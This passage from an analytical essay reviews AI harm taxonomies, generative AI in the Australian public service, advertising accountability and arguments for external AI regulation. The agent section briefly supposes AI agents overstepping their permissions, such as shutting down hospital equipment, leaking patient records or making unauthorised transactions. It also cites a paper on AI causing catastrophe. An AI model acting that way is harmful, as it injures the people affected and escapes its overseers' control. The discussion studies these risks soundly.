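Shelby and colleagues raise several of the main objections to the taxonomy themselves. Their sources were mostly in English, reflected Western views and left out much of the work of community campaigners. The taxonomy might therefore miss a harm familiar to people in Lagos or Dhaka because no English-language computing paper had described it. Shelby and colleagues accept this and call for research in which communities define harms for themselves. That is a reasonable plan for a later version, but it doesn't help a company that uses the present list to review a product for worldwide use.

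The 2023 paper also acknowledges what it calls a paradox, which is that the taxonomy makes people less dependent on the assumptions of whoever is in the room but can also draw attention away from harms it omits. It recommends that users keep thinking critically and expand or narrow the categories to suit the case. The disability review shows that this is possible, since the researchers applied the taxonomy and still found three new patterns. However, they were looking for gaps. A product manager with a launch deadline might reasonably stop after finding one harm in each category.

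The taxonomy offers no guidance on severity or remedies. It counts both a smart light that fails to detect someone and a system that wrongly denies a kidney transplant as harms, without ranking them. Shelby and colleagues say they "do not offer normative guidance" on evaluating or controlling harms, and that nobody should use the list to calculate a system's total harm. They intended it to supplement existing risk assessments, which is sensible if the company has a good assessment process, but the taxonomy can't make up for a bad one.

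A harm is also not always a wrong. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished a setback to someone's interests from a violation of what others owe them. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who could never repay it sets back that person's immediate interests, but perhaps doesn't wrong them. The taxonomy deals with this distinction partly by defining its categories in moral terms, such as "unjust" hierarchies and "inequitable" distribution, but users still have to decide what is unjust. They also have to weigh a system's benefits, which the taxonomy doesn't cover.

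In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) makes the broader criticism that reducing harms one at a time leaves the system that produces them in place. He compares this approach to whac-a-mole. Johnson never mentions the paper by Shelby's team, although his title might suggest a reply to it. He relies on the communications scholar Mike Ananny, and on an article in which Davis, Williams and Yang argue that designers should use algorithms to correct existing inequality instead of trying to ignore it.

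One of Johnson's examples is exam-monitoring software at the University of Southern California, which had a higher error rate for students with darker skin. Ananny, who served on the task force that investigated it, argued that the error could lie in the data and models, in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in teachers who accepted the software's warnings without question, or in a university that relied on large classes and little staff time. Fixing only the model would not address the other three possible sources.

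Shelby and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that remedying sociotechnical harms takes social and cultural change as well as technical fixes. The criticism therefore applies more to how a company might use their table than to their argument. A team could work through all twenty sub-types and never ask whether the university should monitor students by software at all. No row covers that question directly, although considering "loss of agency or control" might lead someone to it.

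The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that discrimination is too narrow a concept to cover the many harms of automated decisions, and that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. The first point supports a broad taxonomy like Shelby's. The second means that someone still has to study the organisation using the algorithm, which takes the kind of fieldwork the lab does elsewhere.

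### AI agents and newer taxonomies

Shelby's team finished collecting sources several months before the release of ChatGPT and well before companies began selling AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases or changing software with little supervision. Saleh and Paprzycki (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, find that technical research on agents still pays too little attention to their social consequences. A list that starts with effects on people is therefore useful.

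Many of the harms that agents can cause fit the 2023 categories. For example, an agent that sends a patient's records to the wrong address violates the patient's privacy. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, lists several similar harms, including exposed personal information, damaged reputations and unauthorised transactions. It also includes harm from an agent's failure to act, which is harder to place in Shelby's scheme. A quality-of-service harm in that scheme means that a product works worse for some groups, but an agent that failed to renew any customer's insurance would affect them all equally.

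The 2023 taxonomy also sorts harms by their effects, not their causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead distinguishes harms in which an AI system's own decisions are a major cause from those in which AI makes a malicious person more capable. It reserves "sociotechnical risk" for dangers that arise mainly from interactions among people, institutions and technology, a narrower use of "sociotechnical" than Shelby's. Identifying the cause matters for prevention. A hospital might lose power because an agent shut down the wrong equipment or because a criminal used AI to attack the grid. Patients would suffer the same harm, but limiting the agent's permissions would prevent only the first kind of outage.

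Agents might each work as intended but cause damage together. Shelby and colleagues list flash crashes, sudden market falls that can follow when automated financial systems fail, as a macro socio-economic harm, but their taxonomy gives no way to predict them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses diagrams of how agents, people and other software interact to try to predict such harms, on the assumption that systems with similar structures will produce similar risks.

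Some newer lists are longer. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) sets out HARM66+, whose many separate entries include harms to ecosystems, the financial system and artistic heritage. More entries make omissions less likely, but Shelby's team kept to five categories so that a beginner could use them. A company building a shopping agent could start with those five to consider who might be harmed, then use an agent-specific list to check what the software could buy, delete or disclose without asking anyone.

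## AI in government and the case for regulation, 2025 and 2026

Henne's more recent work on AI concerns the institutions that might prevent algorithmic harms, including the government agencies that use AI, the companies that sell it and the regulators that could hold both to account.

### Generative AI in the Australian public service

*The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 interviews with 37 senior public servants in Australia about using AI to design and carry out policy. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or other content. The interviewees came from 22 federal, state and territory agencies. The interviews took place online between November 2024 and January 2025 and lasted 33 minutes on average. Henne was one of the paper's six authors, but it doesn't mention the lab, and the business school at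 UNSW Canberra paid for the research.

Most of the use they described was internal and administrative. Officials used Microsoft Copilot to take minutes, find documents and draft briefs, and some agencies had built assistants that answered staff questions using the agency's own policies and legislation. AI also helped summarise submissions to public consultations. Agencies that dealt directly with the public or held sensitive client data were more wary.

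Some interviewees hoped for a transformation. "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?" one asked. Others thought the tools overhyped. Nearly all expected AI to assist public servants rather than replace them, and many hoped it would take over repetitive tasks so that staff could spend more time on complex problems. The researchers' summary article was titled *Senior Public Servants Think GenAI Will Boost Productivity* (2025), but one official said that the Copilot trial was less about efficiency than about better service. The study didn't measure productivity, and Yang and Goldenfein (2025), who interviewed officials in the state of Victoria at about the same time, wrote that the evidence of a gain was far from clear.

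Interviewees often worried about accuracy. Generative AI can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, and an adviser who misses the error may pass it on to a minister. Interviewees also feared that a model trained on old government records would repeat past unfairness to First Nations people, disabled people and women. Some tools process data overseas, in breach of Australian requirements. Licences were expensive, and data centres' energy and water use conflicted with governments' environmental aims.

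*GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, by Dickinson, Hart and colleagues, reports that many agencies were still cautious because of Robodebt. Robodebt was a federal scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts, many of which people didn't owe. One interviewee thought most of its problems were human, because officials hadn't taken their existing obligations seriously. This is a reason to doubt the safeguard that interviewees widely supported, keeping "a human in the loop". An official might accept the software's answer because, as one interviewee put it, "maybe it knows something that I don't".

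Agencies could also end up with fewer capable staff. Experienced staff had begun to use AI for minutes and first drafts, tasks that junior staff used to learn from. In ten years, an agency might still have a person check every AI-written brief, but that person might have no experience of writing briefs.

Some agencies blocked tools like ChatGPT on work devices, but some staff got around the ban. One interviewee used a personal iPad and paid for the subscription. Such a ban may leave an agency knowing less about how its staff use AI than if it had approved and monitored a tool.

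Hart and colleagues recommend that governments state what they want AI to improve and then measure whether it does. Governments' AI strategies should fit their environmental commitments and public service values such as accountability and impartiality. Agencies should keep people responsible for decisions, record what AI contributed so that they can answer freedom of information requests, and train staff at every level, including executives. One interviewee, who was not a specialist but had suddenly become responsible for AI, expected people higher up to face "some pretty gnarly decisions" about it.

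The recommendations are sensible, but the interviews are better evidence of what officials thought about AI than of what it did. The researchers found participants partly through referrals and professional networks, and some executives who oversaw technology admitted they rarely used the tools. The researchers did not interview the members of the public whom a bad policy would affect. The tools have also changed a great deal since January 2025.

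Five of the six researchers later published a journal article that appears to use the same interviews. According to a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, *How public servants use Generative AI in their work* (2026), agencies felt they had to adopt technology they didn't fully understand, while their own rules changed slowly.

### Timing and accountability in advertising

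In *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability*, Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues (2025) examined this belief that technology moves too fast for regulators. Five of the six authors list JusTech as an affiliation, so the paper is much more clearly the lab's work than the public service study.

In the title, a *black box* is a system whose workings outsiders can't see, and to unblackbox it is to show how it works. *Sociotemporalities* are shared ideas about time, such as how fast an industry ought to develop, together with actual deadlines and timetables. The paper is about how ideas of time affect who has to answer for AI and how they have to do it.

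Its case study is targeted advertising. Companies infer people's interests and characteristics from what they do online, then, while a page loads, auction the chance to show each person an advertisement. Hardcastle's team had designed TATE, a prototype that could record which companies and processes lay behind a particular advertisement. They meant it to start discussion rather than to be used. Between 2016 and 2018 they presented it to 24 people in advertising technology, publishing, public policy, campaigning organisations and research, and asked what such transparency could achieve. In 2024 the authors went back to these interviews to study what the interviewees had said about time, and compared their expectations with what had happened since.

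Many interviewees believed that technology changes faster than anyone can design and enforce rules for it, which scholars call the *pacing problem*. One policy specialist warned against a framework that would be "already obsolete by the time you get to the regulator". Another thought that the industry might be too young to regulate, and that rules might come later, when "dodgy little companies" had given way to a few large ones. One publisher had an entire team preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which was due to apply from May 2018. It would have welcomed something like TATE only afterwards.

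Together, these beliefs imply that regulators have few opportunities to act. While an industry is young, its firms may disappear before a regulator has investigated them. Once only a few large companies remain, they are easy to find, but they have the resources to resist, and many other businesses depend on them. A tight deadline at that stage may hurt small firms most. One participant from publishing feared that large companies would meet any formal requirement without really changing what they did.

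The profit motive was also an obstacle. A participant from advertising technology said that profit comes from knowing something other people don't, and that established companies took advantage of the lack of transparency. Such companies may find it convenient to argue either that it is too early to regulate or that it is too late.

The interviewees turned out to be poor judges of what was practical. They dismissed web standards such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that let users ask sites not to track them. A similar standard, Global Privacy Control, has since become more widely adopted and may be enforceable under Californian law. They thought paying users to click on advertisements was more realistic, but few people have taken it up.

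This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that the time for regulation hasn't come or has already passed. But it doesn't show that the pacing problem is imaginary. Regulators can take years to write a rule, and a rule about one tracking method is little use after companies have switched to another. Hardcastle and colleagues also suggest that different timing for the GDPR could have given smaller companies room to try more transparent practices. That is plausible, but the team's 24 interviews, originally conducted for another purpose, can't establish it.

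### Henne's argument for outside enforcement

In her 2026 interview with Hosking, Henne also made a brief, broader argument about who should regulate AI. Part of it appears only in Hosking's paraphrase, but earlier work by Henne and her RegNet colleagues gives some of the detail.

Henne believes that self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, works only where the industry has settled norms and values and agrees on the need to prevent harm. Even then, a government or another outside body often has to impose sanctions to maintain the norms. Doctors, for example, broadly agree that they should not injure patients, yet Healy and Braithwaite concluded in *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* (2006) that self-regulation by the health professions was improving but "no longer enough".

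In Henne's view, AI doesn't yet have this combination of norms and outside enforcement. She had made a similar case with four other members or affiliates of the lab in *Barriers to Regulating AI* (Lee, Orr and colleagues, 2023), which cites a 2019 count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines agreed fairly well on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but there was much less agreement on what a company must do to satisfy them. Companies could interpret the guidelines as they liked and mostly faced no legal penalty for ignoring them.

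Lee and colleagues also argue that large technology companies benefit from this confusion. With so many codes to choose from, a company can present self-regulation as a responsible option and oppose stricter laws as a threat to innovation.

### Ritualism

Rules can also fail after everyone has accepted them. Henne warned Hosking about ritualism, or "policy that looks great" but that people don't carry out.

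The term comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he described five ways people adapt to the values of their society: conformity, innovation, ritualism, retreatism and rebellion. RegNet's founders, John and Valerie Braithwaite, developed the idea for regulation. By their definition, ritualists accept the official means of reaching a regulatory goal while "losing all focus on achieving the goals or outcomes themselves". The human rights scholars Charlesworth and Larking quote this definition in an interview with Allegra Lab about United Nations human rights reviews. A government can attend every meeting and submit every report for such a review without caring whether anything improves.

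*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) examines ritualism in nursing homes. According to a review by Aherne (2009), the book draws on about three decades of research in the United States, England and Australia. Ritualism in this setting might mean that a home writes a detailed care plan for each resident to satisfy inspectors, then files the plans where the night staff never see them.

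In a later Australian case, the policy site Pearls and Irritations reported that 45 of the company Bupa's 72 nursing homes had failed health and safety standards, and that inspectors saw a serious risk to residents in 22 of them. The regulator withheld funding from 13 homes and stopped them from taking new residents, but media reports suggested that even this hadn't made managers act. The case is awkward for Henne's argument because an outside body could already impose sanctions, so AI would need a regulator whose penalties companies can't treat as routine.

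Similar rituals could easily develop around AI. A department might require an impact assessment for every new tool, and busy staff might copy the previous one and change the name. The requirement for a human in the loop is probably even more likely to become a ritual. An official can comply with it by approving four hundred automated recommendations a day, even if she doesn't have time to read them.

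Lee and colleagues describe a more deliberate problem, *ethics-washing*, in which a company uses ethical language to make its ordinary business look responsible. Ritualists may be sincere, which can make them harder to catch. The staff who copy the assessment may believe that completing the form is what safety requires.

### Small harms, aviation and Australia's role

Henne told Hosking that "we are really good at identifying certain kinds of acute risk" but less able to identify seemingly minor systemic problems that could cascade when many people use a technology. An acute risk is one of sudden, visible harm, such as a chatbot recommending a fatal dose of medicine.

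AI summaries of public consultations could lead to systemic harm. Each summary might leave out a few unusual submissions. No single omission matters much, but if every department uses similar software, ministers may gradually stop hearing from people with uncommon problems.

Henne suggests that regulators could learn from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation, how to reward good practice and when to pause a technology, but she doesn't specify which practices to copy. One possible model for acute risks is the power of aviation authorities to ground a type of aircraft after a crash. Reports of near misses may be more useful for systemic risks because they can reveal a small fault that keeps recurring. However, a pilot usually notices a near miss, while an official reading a distorted summary may not realize that anything is missing.

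She also thinks Australia is well placed to pilot different regulatory models. It has a reputation for regulatory innovation and strong relationships in Asia and the Pacific, where countries are moving towards *sovereign AI*, systems under their own national control. A pilot needs some way of judging results. According to RegNet, Henne co-authored RegValue 1.0, a tool for measuring a regulation's value as well as its burden. Her colleague Veronica Taylor led its design and trial with the Australian Capital Territory government.

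However, Australia's size limits what it could test. In the public service interviews, officials said individual Australian agencies might have little influence when negotiating with AI vendors, most of them from Silicon Valley. Australia could much more easily try out rules for its own departments than change how an American company trains a model.

### The case for softer rules

Many people who urge caution about regulation accept that AI can cause serious harm but doubt that governments know enough to write good rules. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that there is little consensus on which harms regulation should address or how. They write that computer scientists propose measures that may be illegal, while lawyers propose measures that may be technically impossible.

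*Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical research and expertise in AI governance, argues that poorly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could burden research without making products safe. They could also protect large AI companies from competition, since a company with a legal department can afford costs that would put a start-up out of business. Publishers in the advertising study had a similar complaint about the GDPR.

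Delay also carries risks. One senior official told Hart and colleagues that people always talk about the risks of something new, "but not about the default". If a benefits office takes eight months to decide a claim and often gets it wrong, a long wait for perfect AI rules could hurt claimants whom a better system would have helped.

Given these points, a government could reasonably start with voluntary standards, learn from their use, and pass laws once both the harm and the remedy were clear. This is close to responsive regulation, which also begins with persuasion. Lee and colleagues also reject a single set of rules for all AI, because different groups face different harms.

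The main disagreement with Henne is over what happens when persuasion fails. A responsive regulator has sanctions in reserve, which a purely voluntary scheme lacks. Waiting for clarity can also make later action harder. Hardcastle and colleagues report that a few companies still dominated advertising technology in 2025, despite years of attempts by regulators in several countries to reduce their power. This weakens the idea that regulators can safely wait for a market to mature, though it doesn't prove that earlier rules would have worked.

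### Tests in Australia and Europe

Neither side's argument has had a clear test in Australia yet. Hosking describes the government's approach to AI regulation as still taking shape. In the public service interviews, officials said they had to keep track of several federal agencies developing policy at once, while the states and territories made their own arrangements.

Part of the debate in Canberra is about who should build AI. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported in October that local companies and experts had asked a Senate committee for more support for domestic AI, even if the government had to bypass free trade agreements to buy it. A local supplier might be easier to supervise than a foreign one, but the government would still have to decide what the supplier owes people harmed by its system and who should enforce that duty.

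The European Union has gone further towards binding law. Its AI Act came into force in 2024 and applies in stages, so it has a much shorter record of enforcement than the GDPR. Lee and colleagues describe a Swedish school that was fined under the GDPR for testing facial recognition on its students, whose consent wasn't free because the school had power over them. A voluntary code could hardly have had the same effect. But binding law can encourage ritualism too. The GDPR's protection against automated decisions applies only when software decides alone, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision without much thought.

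AI laboratories could also agree on limits among themselves, such as how capable a system may become before it has passed certain safety tests. Such an agreement could help create the settled norms that Henne considers necessary. By her reasoning, it would probably also need an outside body to check compliance and penalise violations, since each laboratory could gain an advantage by going slightly further than its rivals.

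An international body seems unlikely to take on that job soon. The policy institute Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, and that lasting international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

Some people want limits on AI because they fear a catastrophe or a loss of human control. Henne doesn't discuss either in the Hosking interview, *Barriers to Regulating AI*, or the advertising paper, and ANU's selection of her recent publications includes no titles about them. Her remark about small problems that cascade isn't about AI takeover, and her views on that risk are unknown.
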